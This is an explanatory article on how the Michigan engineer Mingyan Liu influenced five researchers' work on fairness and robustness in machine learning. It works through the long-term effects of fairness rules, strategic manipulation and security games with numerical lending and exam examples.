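# Mingyan Liu's Influence Through Her Students and Collaborators in Fair and Robust Machine Learning

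## Mingyan Liu's research and the five researchers

Mingyan Liu is an electrical and computer engineer at the University of Michigan who studies how people, firms and machines make decisions when one party's choice affects the others. Xueru Zhang, Parinaz Naghizadeh, Kun Jin, Yang Liu and Chaowei Xiao trained or published with her and went on to work on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Some of their work is on fairness (whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably) and some is on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its data contain errors or someone tampers with its inputs).

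### Career and themes

Mingyan Liu received a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Maryland in 2000 and joined the Michigan faculty the same year. Her official biography, University of Michigan Engineering's *Dean Mingyan Liu*, lists her as chair of electrical and computer engineering from 2018 to 2023, associate dean for academic affairs from 2023 to 2026, and dean of engineering since 15 May 2026. Her term as dean runs to 31 July 2029, according to University of Michigan's *Mingyan Liu appointed next U-M Engineering dean* (2026). Xiao, Zhang and Jin all completed their dissertations while she chaired the department.

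In an interview with University of Michigan Engineering (2026), Liu described her subject as networked systems, in which she includes networks of information sources as well as physical devices. She works on how to divide scarce resources among agents who may compete for them, and on incentives that lead those agents to behave in ways that are better for everyone. She also works on sequential decision theory, the study of choices made in a series, where the decision maker learns something from each result that is useful for the next choice.

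Cybersecurity, her main application in recent years, brings most of this together. A firm that secures its own network also protects the firms that connect to it, which pay nothing for the benefit, so each firm has a reason to spend less on security than would be good for the group. An insurer can encourage more spending by charging less to firms that pass a security audit, but it then has to predict how they will respond. Mingyan Liu also co-founded QuadMetrics, which rated firms' cyber risk. FICO, better known for consumer credit scores, bought the company in 2016, and major insurers now use the technology in underwriting.

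A rating of that kind affects a firm roughly as a credit score affects a loan applicant. Someone uses the number to make a decision, so the firm or applicant being rated has a reason to change it. In that respect, moving from cyber insurance to fairness in lending is a fairly small change of topic.

### The five researchers

Mingyan Liu's role as advisor is best documented for Zhang and Jin. Zhang (2021), in *Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, and Jin (2023), in *Strategic Interactions and Incentive Mechanisms on Multi-scale Networks*, both list her as chair of the doctoral committee, the panel that examines a dissertation, and thank her as advisor. The public notice for Xiao's dissertation defence on 12 June 2020, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Xiao, 2020), lists Liu as chair and mentions no other supervisors.

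No committee record has turned up for Naghizadeh. Naghizadeh (2017), a biographical note in *Network games with applications in cyber security*, lists a Michigan doctorate in 2016 and then a postdoctoral post there, but no advisor or dissertation title. Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu (2016), in *Opting Out of Incentive Mechanisms*, studied security as a public good with no other coauthors, so the two women were certainly working together by then. Academic Tree's *Mingyan Liu*, a directory that its users edit, also lists joint papers on cyber insurance and on public goods in networks, both from 2018. Liu probably supervised Naghizadeh, but these sources don't confirm it.

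Yang Liu's case is similar, but the sources also disagree on dates. A short University of Washington biography, *Yang Liu*, dates his Michigan doctorate to 2015, before a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and a post at UC Santa Cruz. A UC Santa Cruz page lists a bachelor's degree in 2013 and the doctorate in 2019. The later date would leave about two years for the fellowship, the faculty appointment and a million-dollar grant, which he held by February 2021. The earlier date also fits better with *An Online Learning Approach to Improving the Quality of Crowd-Sourcing*, another two-author paper (Yang Liu and Mingyan Liu, 2015). No committee record or dissertation title has been found for him either.

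Parinaz Naghizadeh is an assistant professor at UC San Diego after four years at Ohio State University, according to UC San Diego's page on her. Chaowei Xiao is an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to a January 2026 profile from his laboratory, SaFoLab.

| Researcher | Formal relation to Mingyan Liu | Dissertation | Shared work | Post in 2026 |
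|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xueru Zhang | Doctoral student; Mingyan Liu chaired the committee | *Socially Responsible Machine Learning: On the Preservation of Individual Privacy and Fairness* (2021) | Privacy in distributed learning; long-term effects of fair decisions | Not confirmed |
| Parinaz Naghizadeh | Michigan doctorate and postdoctoral post; no committee record found | Title not found (doctorate 2016) | Security as a public good; cyber insurance; joint grant | Assistant professor, UC San Diego |
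| Kun Jin | Doctoral student; Mingyan Liu chaired the committee | *Strategic Interactions and Incentive Mechanisms on Multi-scale Networks* (2023) | Network games; people who respond to decision rules | Not confirmed |
| Yang Liu | Michigan doctorate; no committee record found | Title not found (doctorate probably 2015) | Quality of crowdsourced data; joint grant | Not confirmed; at UC Santa Cruz in 2021 |
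| Chaowei Xiao | Mingyan Liu chaired the committee | *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2020) | Inputs altered to fool a model | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins; researcher, NVIDIA |

### The NSF and Amazon grant

The joint grant in the table, "Fairness in Machine Learning with Human in the Loop", began in early 2021. It totaled $1 million, with $625,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, and $375,000 from Amazon, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Computer scientist Yang Liu wins $1M grant for research on fairness* (2021). Yang Liu led the project from Santa Cruz. Ohio State University's *Tracing back to bias* lists the other investigators as Mingyan Liu at Michigan, Naghizadeh at Ohio State and Ming Yin at Purdue University.

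Most fairness research at the time tested whether a model treated groups fairly once, on a fixed dataset. The four investigators wanted to know what happens over many rounds of decisions. Purdue University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the question as how people in different groups react to an AI system's fair or unfair decisions, and how those reactions change the system's data, its later decisions and people's welfare. Naghizadeh pointed to job advertising and to software that predicts reoffending for US courts. In both, she said, biased algorithms can worsen the bias in the data that developers will use to train later algorithms.

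The plan had a mathematical half and an experimental half. In the experiment, people recruited online would each receive a profile and apply for something like a loan. The system would decide on each application and explain what to change, and the applicant could then try again. Yang Liu told UC Santa Cruz that researchers typically lack good data on how people respond to decisions over time. This lack of data is a weakness in this line of work because its theorems depend on assumptions about that behaviour.

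The grant also supported the students. Jin acknowledges award IIS-2040800, and Zhang acknowledges CNS-2040800, almost certainly the same award with a different prefix. Zhang's dissertation is from 2021, however, so it must have been well under way before the grant began.

### A lending example

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B, and that 600 applicants in A and 400 in B would repay. The qualification rate, the share of applicants who would repay, is therefore 60 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B. The bank can't see who would repay, so it approves everyone with a credit score at or above a cutoff of 600. Suppose that in both groups this cutoff lets through 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones. The bank then approves 480 + 80 = 560 people in A, and 320 + 120 = 440 in B.

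This policy satisfies equal opportunity, the rule that qualified people in each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate, because that rate is 80 per cent in both. It breaks demographic parity, the rule that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate, because 56 per cent of A get a loan and only 44 per cent of B. In symbols, let D = 1 mean approval, Y = 1 mean qualified, and S be the group:

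- Demographic parity: P(D=1 | S=A) = P(D=1 | S=B)
- Equal opportunity: P(D=1 | Y=1, S=A) = P(D=1 | Y=1, S=B)

The 12-point gap equals the difference between the groups' qualification rates (0.2) times the difference between the approval rates of qualified and unqualified applicants (0.6). With one cutoff for everyone, the gap disappears only if the groups have the same qualification rate or if qualified and unqualified applicants are approved at the same rate.

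The bank could instead lower the cutoff for B until it approves 560 people there too. Suppose they include 360 of the 400 qualified applicants and 200 of the 600 unqualified ones. Demographic parity now holds, but equal opportunity fails because 90 per cent of qualified applicants in B get a loan, compared with 80 per cent in A. The bank can also expect 200 defaults in B, compared with 80 in A.

All of this covers only one round of decisions. In a feedback loop, decisions change how people behave or whether they stay, which changes the data behind the next decisions. With the single cutoff, if a quarter of rejected applicants never apply again, A loses 110 people and B loses 140. The next year B makes up just over 49 per cent of the pool instead of half, and if nothing else changes, its share keeps shrinking even though the policy satisfies equal opportunity throughout.

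Under demographic parity, each group would have lost 110 people. But 200 borrowers in B would also have had a default on their records, which could make it harder for them to qualify later. Which policy serves B better depends on how people react, and neither definition includes that information. *Long-Term Impacts of Fair Machine Learning* describes two models of such reactions, and in them some common fairness criteria end up reinforcing discrimination.

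### The Stackelberg game

Besides choosing whether to come back, applicants can adjust to the rule. Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move first and the others choose their best response. Here the bank moves first by announcing its cutoff. Say a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point of credit score takes $20 worth of money and effort to gain. Anyone up to 50 points short will find it worthwhile to close the gap, though at exactly 50 they only break even. A cutoff of 600 therefore admits, in practice, everyone who started at 550 or above.

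A bank that foresees this predicts the applicants' best response, x*(θ), to each possible cutoff θ, then picks the θ that maximises its own payoff U(θ, x*(θ)). The best cutoff depends on how applicants raise their scores. Gaming changes a person's features but not their qualification, as when someone moves debt between accounts to look better on paper. If every extra point comes from gaming, a bank that wants to lend to the same people as before has to announce a cutoff of 650, and an applicant who started at 600 must spend $1,000 worth of effort to get the same loan. Improvement changes both features and qualification, and a bank that expects it may prefer a cutoff that applicants can reach.

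An insurer who offers a discount for passing an audit is in the same position as the bank, which is one reason to look for a connection between Mingyan Liu's security research and the later work on lending. Jin's dissertation covers both sides, with one chapter on planners who intervene in a network of agents and another on subsidies for people who face a classifier.

### Evidence of influence

Evidence of how much Mingyan Liu influenced the five researchers comes from supervision, joint papers, and their later independent work that reuses one of her models or questions.

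A committee record establishes that Mingyan Liu took responsibility for a dissertation, but not who came up with its ideas. Jin credits Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, another member of the committee, with great help in the dissertation's fundamental work. Acknowledgements are poor evidence of who contributed what, because students tend to follow a form. Jin's thanks to Mingyan Liu share whole phrases with those that Zhang wrote two years earlier. There is better evidence that she supervises well. Dau (2026), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2026 Faculty Mentoring Awards*, lists her among five winners of the Distinguished Graduate Mentoring Award from Michigan's graduate school, which takes nominations from graduate students and faculty. The award doesn't show that she chose her students' research problems, since a good mentor may let students find their own.

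Joint papers show that Mingyan Liu worked on a particular problem with a particular method at a particular date. Without committee records for Naghizadeh and Yang Liu, these papers are most of the evidence for her influence on them. The 2015 and 2016 papers are stronger evidence because they had only two authors each, but an author list doesn't show which of the two had the idea.

The researchers' independent work could be the most persuasive evidence of Mingyan Liu's influence because she had no hand in it, but it is also the easiest to over-interpret. Demographic parity and the Stackelberg game are widely used, so a researcher could have picked them up anywhere. The case is much stronger where a later paper keeps an unusual assumption from a joint paper and cites that paper. Even then, the influence may not have come through her. Zhang names Jin, Yang Liu and Naghizadeh among the people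 she worked with, and Jin names all four of the others, so one former student could have passed a model to another. Ideas can also pass from the younger researcher to the older. Yang Liu, for example, led the joint project with Mingyan Liu and Naghizadeh.

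## Xueru Zhang on the long-term effects of fair decisions

Before she turned to fairness, Xueru Zhang worked with Mingyan Liu on privacy. They studied parties that train one model together, each on its own private data, by exchanging intermediate results over many rounds. Each party adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's record from the results, a standard called differential privacy. The noise reduces accuracy, and each round leaks a little more information. Zhang's *Research Statement* describes two remedies: reusing earlier results, so that only half of the updates leak anything, and making the algorithm robust enough to tolerate more noise. Liu coauthored all the papers behind these methods. The fairness papers also deal with a guarantee that holds in one round and may weaken over many.

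### Group retention

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when people leave a system that serves them badly. They give the example of speech recognition software. If it misunderstands non-native speakers, some of them stop using it, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the software gets worse for those who remain. Mingyan Liu and Mohammad Mahdi Khalili are coauthors, and Khalili contributed equally with Zhang.

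In the model, the size of group k changes from one step to the next as follows:

N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · π_k(θ_k(t)) + β_k

Here N_k is the expected number of users in the group, β_k is the number of new arrivals, θ_k is the cutoff that the decision maker applies to the group, and π_k is the retention rate, the probability that a user stays for another step. In the main case, retention depends on accuracy through π_k = ν(L_k(θ_k)), where L_k is the share of the group that the model misclassifies and ν is a decreasing function.

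If retention stays constant, a group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, at N_k = β_k / (1 − π_k). If two groups each have 100 arrivals per step and retention rates of 0.9 and 0.8, they settle at 1,000 and 500 users respectively. Suppose the model then fits the larger group better, and retention moves to 0.92 and 0.7. The groups now settle at 1,250 and 333, and the smaller one drops from a third of all users to about a fifth.

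Retention changes in this way because of how the decision maker picks the cutoffs. At each step it minimises total error, weighting each group by its size, subject to a fairness rule. The rule ties the two cutoffs together, so raising one means raising the other. Each group has a cutoff that would minimise its own errors, but the rule generally doesn't allow both at once, so the decision maker has to compromise, giving the larger group more weight. As that group grows, its cutoff moves closer to the one that minimises its errors, so its errors fall and more of its members stay.

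The main theorem turns this into a general result. It needs a "monotonicity condition": whenever a group's share of users rises, its retention rises and the other group's retention falls. It also assumes that the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and that both are growing. Then, if one group starts with lower retention, its share falls at every step and the gap in retention keeps widening. Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition holds under a single cutoff, demographic parity or equal opportunity, as long as the distribution of scores in each group stays fixed. (Their version of equal opportunity equalises the rate at which unqualified people get accepted, but they note that the analysis is essentially the same for qualified people.) The ratio of the group sizes tends to

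(β_a / β_b) · (1 − π_b) / (1 − π_a)

which is 0.3 / 0.08 = 3.75 in the example.

They also warn that a group may disappear entirely. This can't happen under the equation, because a group never falls below its β_k new arrivals. Its share can shrink towards zero only if the other group's retention approaches 1 or its own arrivals stop. In the speech example, non-native speakers suffer because the developer has too little data on them, whereas the decision maker in the main analysis knows both groups' score distributions exactly. The harm in the main analysis comes from the weighting and the tied cutoffs. With separate cutoffs and no fairness rule, each group would keep its own best cutoff whatever its size, and the spiral wouldn't start.

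Zhang and colleagues propose equalising whatever makes people leave. If errors drive departures, the decision maker should equalise error rates, and the groups' sizes then keep the same ratio as their arrivals, β_a / β_b. For more complicated dynamics, they search for pairs of cutoffs at which both groups settle at a stable size, and choose the pairs that bring the size ratio closest to the arrival ratio.

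Equalizing error rates can reduce the total number of users, since equal rates needn't be low. If both groups in the example had retention of 0.85, each would settle at 667 users, for a total of 1,333 instead of 1,583. A company that cares only about its number of users would prefer the unequal outcome. The method also treats the arrival ratio as fair, even where past discrimination explains why few people from a group arrive.

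In simulations with the usual criteria, one group came to make up most of the users even in cases where the other had more arrivals. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, which records people's personal characteristics and whether they earn at least $50,000. The dataset doesn't include departures, so they generated them from their own equation. The experiment shows that the spiral can occur with realistic features, but it isn't evidence about how people behave.

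### Qualification over time

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, kept everyone in the system and let their qualifications change instead. Yang Liu joined Zhang and Mingyan Liu on this paper. In each group the qualification rate α evolves as

α(t+1) = g_0 · (1 − α(t)) + g_1 · α(t)

where g_0 is the average chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and g_1 the average chance that a qualified person stays so. Both depend on the decisions people get. The model has four transition probabilities, T_yd, each the chance of being qualified next time for someone with qualification y (0 or 1) who received decision d (0 for rejection, 1 for approval). T_01, for example, applies to an unqualified person who gets the loan.

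Approval can raise or lower a person's chance of being qualified next time. The paper calls the increase the "leg-up" effect, which occurs perhaps because a loan gives people access to better resources. It calls the decrease the "lack of motivation" effect, which occurs because approved people make less effort.

The bank in the lending example uses a single cutoff that approves 80 per cent of qualified and 20 per cent of unqualified applicants in both groups. One of the paper's simulations uses leg-up values for T_00, T_01, T_10 and T_11 of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 in one group, here A, and 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 in the other, here B. For A, g_0 = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42 and g_1 = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. A's qualification rate rises from 60 to 66 per cent after one round and settles at 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 70 per cent. B's rate falls from 40 to 37 per cent after one round and settles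 near 35. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 35, although equal opportunity holds throughout.

If the bank now uses the lower cutoff for B, it approves 90 per cent of qualified applicants and a third of unqualified ones. The lack-of-motivation case swaps the effects of approval and rejection. This example keeps the cutoffs fixed to simplify the arithmetic, but in the paper the lender recalculates them every round.

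| Effect of approval | Long-run rate in A | B, same cutoff | B, lower cutoff | Gap, same cutoff | Gap, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 70.0% | 34.6% | 42.2% | 35.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Lack of motivation | 53.3% | 47.7% | 43.3% | 5.6 points | 10.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups that have the same score distributions but respond differently to decisions. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap under the leg-up effect and widen it under lack of motivation. In one lack-of-motivation simulation, the gap was 18.5 points with no fairness rule, 21.1 under equal opportunity and 28.0 under demographic parity. In one leg-up simulation, it was 61.3 points with no fairness rule, 48.7 under equal opportunity and 36.1 under demographic parity.

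Differences in scores matter too. If the groups would reach the same qualification rate without either rule, but equally qualified people in them tend to get different scores, imposing either rule makes the rates unequal. If the groups respond alike but unqualified people in one of them tend to score lower, the leg-up effect again helps, provided that good loans are profitable enough. Equal opportunity then narrows the gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts the other group behind. These comparisons all assume that the system has only one equilibrium.

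The paper proposes three kinds of intervention. A lender can keep the fairness rule but give up some immediate profit, setting lower cutoffs where approval helps people and higher ones where it harms them. This raises qualification in both groups. It can also drop the rule and set separate cutoffs to equalise long-run qualification rates, although that isn't always possible. With the leg-up values above, A's rate would settle at 44 per cent if the bank rejected everyone and 83 per cent if it approved everyone, while B's would settle at 17 and 62.5 per cent. The bank can therefore equalise the groups at a rate between 44 and 62.5 per cent, but only by pushing A below the 70 per cent it would otherwise reach. The third option is to change the transition probabilities, for instance by supporting borrowers or rejected applicants. Raising any of these four probabilities always raises the long-run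 qualification rate.

In experiments with data, Zhang and colleagues first used FICO credit scores, with starting repayment rates of 34 per cent for African American borrowers and 76 per cent for white borrowers. They assumed a leg-up effect and varied its size. Demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. When qualified people were unlikely to stay qualified after a rejection, equal opportunity could even increase inequality.

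They then modelled decisions about whether to imprison someone, using 5,278 records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The initial reoffending rates were 52.3 per cent for African American defendants and 39.1 per cent for white defendants. When they assumed that prison reduces reoffending, the rate kept oscillating in 29 per cent of the settings they tried, and imprisoning more people lowered it in all the stable ones. When they assumed that prison increases reoffending, imprisoning fewer people lowered the rate in 99 per cent of settings. These results mostly follow from the assumption about prison, which the dataset can't test. The researchers acknowledge that transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can alter the conclusions.

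### Learning without knowing the dynamics

In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), Yin, Raab and colleagues, including Mingyan Liu and Yang Liu, used reinforcement learning to try to avoid having to specify the transitions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and learns which sequence works best. Zhang is not a coauthor. The NSF award from the joint grant provided some of the funding.

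At each step the learner sees the population's current mix of features, qualifications and groups, and chooses a classifier. It receives a reward for accuracy, r, and a separate score for fairness, g. It must maximise the expected total of r over H steps while keeping the expected total of g above a set level. Since it can learn only by making real decisions, it can't satisfy the fairness requirement from the start. The paper therefore measures both "regret", the accuracy lost compared with the best policy, and "distortion", the amount by which fairness misses the required level.

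Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, runs for K episodes of H steps each. It estimates the long-run accuracy and fairness of each possible choice, and adds a bonus for choices it has little data on, so that it tries them. It then favours the choices with the highest weighted total of accuracy and fairness. After each episode, it increases the weight on fairness if its fairness estimate is below the required level. Because there are infinitely many possible cutoffs, the algorithm divides them into regions, selects a region and picks a point there at random.

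Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret and distortion both grow at most in proportion to H²√(d³K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features used to describe the system. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. This is slow for a system that makes decisions about people. The simulated episodes lasted 100 or 150 steps, which would be at least a century if each step were a year of lending. The proof also requires transitions and rewards to be linear in the d features. In the experiments, a neural network estimated suitable features before the learner started.

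The authors also adapted an existing deep learning method into one they call R-TD3, which has no theoretical guarantee. It puts most of the weight on accuracy early in an episode and gradually shifts it to fairness.

In a simulation built on the Adult data, classifiers that optimised only the current step drove the groups' qualification rates apart and did worse in the long run. Both learning methods moved the groups towards high qualification rates. In a synthetic population where more approvals led to lower qualification, L-UCBFair gave up immediate reward to get higher qualification later. On one task, which required equal qualification rates, R-TD3 achieved a lower average loss than L-UCBFair, the algorithm with the guarantee.

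The authors wrote the simulator themselves, using a model from evolutionary game theory, so the dynamics were unknown only to the learner. They say that a real test would require deployment on people, which would raise practical and ethical problems, and that reduced utility may be hard to justify to those affected. The learner also has data on who is qualified across the whole population, whereas a bank finds out only whether the people it lends to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper, shows that naive solutions don't guarantee long-term fairness when labels are missing in this way.

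### What was new

Two papers from 2018 had already made important parts of the argument. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the retention paper, Hashimoto and colleagues had modelled users who leave because of poor accuracy. They proposed minimising the error of the worst-served group, which can stop any group from disappearing. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia T. Liu and colleagues, had shown that fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to help. In its lending model, both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise that group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

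Hashimoto and colleagues didn't study fairness rules, however, and Lydia Liu and colleagues followed only one round of feedback. The 2019 paper combined the two problems by analyzing how fairness rules affect who remains over an unlimited number of rounds. This was an advance, though a fairly small one, on existing work.

The qualification paper also had close predecessors. Zhang and colleagues cite two research teams that studied long-run qualification in 2019 but assumed that the decision maker can see who is qualified and that every group responds in the same way. By dropping the assumption of identical responses, Zhang and colleagues could show that the same rule can help or harm depending on the kind of response, which is probably the most original result in the joint papers. Zhang describes her research as among the earliest theoretical work on long-term effects, which is fair if it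 isn't read as a claim to be first.

Work on learning a fair policy under unknown dynamics also predates 2023. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proposed exploring first and then committing to a policy, aiming to stay close to demographic parity even during learning. Yin and colleagues set a looser requirement that allows early violations. But the earlier method works only with finite sets of states and actions, while L-UCBFair handles continuous ones.

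The retention paper gives little evidence of Mingyan Liu's own influence on its subject. People who leave a classifier resemble the firms that could opt out of a security scheme in her earlier work with Naghizadeh, but the paper doesn't cite that work and builds instead on the 2018 papers on machine learning.

### The objection that the dynamics are assumed

In all three joint papers, the authors chose how people in their models would behave. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers propose a model for a particular domain, show that a policy becomes unfair in it, and suggest a better policy. Yang Liu and Kun Zhang, who co-wrote the qualification paper, also worked on the survey, so it isn't an independent assessment.

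Gohar and colleagues largely concede the objection in their survey. They write that the complexity of real situations and limited access to demographic data make it hard for practitioners to understand the dynamics, and that findings from one application may not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning can learn the dynamics, but it often needs too much data to be practical, so they call for more efficient ways to estimate them. They also report a reason for studying only a single step of feedback, as Lydia Liu and colleagues did, which is that other influences may matter more over longer periods. This is a particular problem for equilibrium results. In the retention example, a group with retention of 0.9 closes a tenth of the remaining distance to its final size at each step, so it needs about seven steps to get halfway, and arrivals and retention would have to stay constant throughout.

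The joint papers still refute the idea that demographic parity always helps in the long run, because one plausible model in which it does harm is enough. This problem matters more to an actual bank choosing a rule, because it would need to know whether approval gives its applicants a leg-up, and none of the three papers measures that.

### Zhang's group at Ohio State

After her doctorate, Zhang became an assistant professor of computer science at Ohio State University, according to her *Profile*. Much of her group's work concerns people who respond strategically to a decision rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) cites four such papers by Zhang and her coauthor Tian Xie, none of them with Mingyan Liu. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) cites two of the same papers, along with the group's work on counterfactual fairness. A 2024 study by Xie and Zhang has the same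 theme as the joint papers with Liu. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, they examined how repeatedly updating a model on data from strategic people can produce long-term disparity, even when each update satisfies a fairness rule.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), by Xie, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, all then at Ohio State, studied people who imitate successful applicants. Most models of strategic classification assume that people know their exact features and can calculate how much effort or money each change will take. But a student preparing for an entrance exam doesn't know what she would score now or after studying. She can study, which may or may not make her qualified, or cheat by paying a qualified person a roughly fixed price to sit the exam for her.

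Let q be the chance that studying succeeds and ε the chance that the college catches a cheat. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified students pass the cutoff, and 40 per cent of those who study without becoming qualified. With q = 0.5, studying gives a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55 per cent chance of admission. If ε is 0.2, cheating gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent, so the choice depends almost entirely on which is easier. If ε is 0.5, cheating gives only 35 per cent, so it has to be much easier than studying to be worthwhile.

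Xie and colleagues prove that raising the cutoff always leads more unqualified people to cheat if q + ε is at least 1. If the sum is below 1, cheating first rises and then falls as the cutoff increases. A college that responds to cheating by raising its standards may therefore make the problem worse.

They also break down how the decision maker's expected payoff changes when it accounts for these responses. It gains from people who improve, and loses from those who try to improve but fail and from those who cheat. By changing the weight on each part, the decision maker can discourage cheating, encourage improvement and, in some cases, make outcomes fairer between groups.

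This paper is good evidence that the joint work influenced Zhang's later research. In Xie and colleagues' model of cheating, people copy, at a random cost, the features of someone qualified. The model comes from the 2022 paper on fairness and manipulation that Zhang wrote with Khalili, Jin, Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu. In that paper, only losses from manipulation changed the payoff. Xie and colleagues take their model of improvement from a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, probably Lydia Liu's study of people who invest in their qualifications.

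## Parinaz Naghizadeh and Kun Jin on people who respond to decision rules

Before they worked on the 2022 paper on manipulation, Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu spent several years studying how to get self-interested firms to pay for network security.

### Security games

In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu (2015) wrote the cost of firm i as

g_i(x) = f_i(x) + h_i(x_i)

where x_i is the firm's own level of security, h_i is what it pays for that level, and f_i is its expected loss from attacks, which can fall when other firms invest too. Firms invest too little because each minimises only its own g_i.

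A planner could correct this by taxing some firms and paying others. Ideally, investment would reach the level that minimises total cost, the taxes would cover the payments, and every firm would prefer joining the scheme to staying out. Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu proved that no tax scheme can guarantee all three in every security game, because a firm that stays out still benefits from the protection that others pay for.

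One of their counterexamples has a central firm connected to several others, which aren't connected to each other. Suppose the central firm is a supplier with nine customers, and each of the ten firms could lose $1 million. A firm's expected loss is $1 million × e^(−x), where x is the total investment by that firm and those it connects to, and each unit of investment costs $100,000. The total cost to all ten firms is lowest when the supplier alone invests about $460,000, which cuts every firm's expected loss to $10,000. If the supplier considered only its own costs, it would spend $230,000 and accept an expected loss of $100,000. It therefore needs a payment of at least $140,000 to join the scheme.

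The customers won't provide that much. If one of them leaves, the supplier keeps investing on behalf of the other eight, and the departing customer's expected loss rises by only $1,111, to $11,111. No customer will pay more than that increase, so the nine contribute at most $10,000. The scheme is $130,000 short, even though it would reduce the ten firms' total costs from $1.23 million to $560,000.

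A planner therefore has to give something up. The Pivotal mechanism charges or pays each firm according to how its participation changes everyone else's costs. All the firms join, but the planner may run a deficit. The Externality mechanism charges firms for the protection they get from others and passes the money to those who provide it. The budget balances, but some firms may do better by leaving. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) had assumed that firms would participate, for instance because a government requires it of its contractors. The choice between the two mechanisms became the subject of a 2014 conference paper, *Budget balance or voluntary participation?*

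Some networks allow a scheme that meets every requirement. But in one set of simulations, both mechanisms came closer to working as firms depended less on each other, which is also when coordination saves the least.

A planner also needs to predict what firms will do, which is difficult if a game has several equilibria. In *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu (2016) studied firms whose best response is

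x_i = max(0, q_i − Σ g_ij x_j)

Here q_i is the total protection that firm i wants, and g_ij is how far firm j's effort replaces firm i's own. A negative g_ij means that firm i has to do more when firm j does, as when attackers pick the weakest target. Let G be the matrix of these weights and I the identity matrix. The game has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the firms' costs and benefits, if and only if I + G is a P-matrix, which means that its determinant is positive and stays positive after deleting any set of rows and the matching columns.

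With two firms, the condition is g_12 × g_21 < 1. Suppose each firm wants one unit of protection. If both weights are 0.5, each firm invests two thirds of a unit. If both weights are 2, there are three equilibria, because both firms can invest a third of a unit, or either one can invest a full unit while the other invests nothing. If both weights are −2, each firm responds to an investment of 0 by investing 1, to 1 by investing 3, and to 3 by investing 7. Each response is larger than the other firm's investment, so the game has no equilibrium.

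Jin continued this work with networks made up of groups, each with its own planner. In one example, a planner has a budget of 25 and its neighbour has none. Because the two groups' efforts reinforce each other, giving the neighbour 9 raises effort in the planner's own group from 8.7 to 9.3, so even a selfish planner would share.

Loan applicants don't protect or endanger each other in this way, so the later models mostly omit the network. They still include the planner, who has to predict how each person will respond to a rule.

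### Fairness rules and cheating

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (2022), studied the kind of cheating that Xie and colleagues later adopted, in which a student hires a stand-in for an entrance exam. The student has to pay before finding out the score. A person with qualification y in group s cheats if

C_s ≤ P(D=1 | Y=y, M=1, S=s) − P(D=1 | Y=y, M=0, S=s)

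where M = 1 means cheating, D = 1 means admission, and C_s is the cost of cheating relative to the value of admission. In other words, people cheat when the cost is no more than the increase in their chance of getting in.

This rule explains why a fairness constraint can encourage or discourage cheating. Suppose the cost of cheating is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among unqualified students. Then the share who cheat equals the gain from cheating.

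| Cutoff | Chance of admission without cheating | Chance with a stand-in | Share who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 98% | 8% |
| Medium | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| High | 2% | 20% | 18% |

Cheating is most useful at the medium cutoff, because most students get in anyway when the cutoff is low, and even the stand-in usually fails when it is high. If demographic parity makes a college lower one group's cutoff from high to medium, cheating in that group rises from 18 to 50 per cent, but lowering it from medium to low reduces cheating to 8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues derive general conditions for both outcomes.

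They also compare decision makers who anticipate cheating with those who don't. Those who anticipate it accept more people from a group that is mostly qualified and fewer from one that is mostly unqualified, probably because cheating makes scores less informative and so they rely more on group averages. Anticipating cheating can therefore make outcomes less fair when only one group is mostly qualified. If both are mostly unqualified, it may reduce the unfairness or even reverse which group is worse off.

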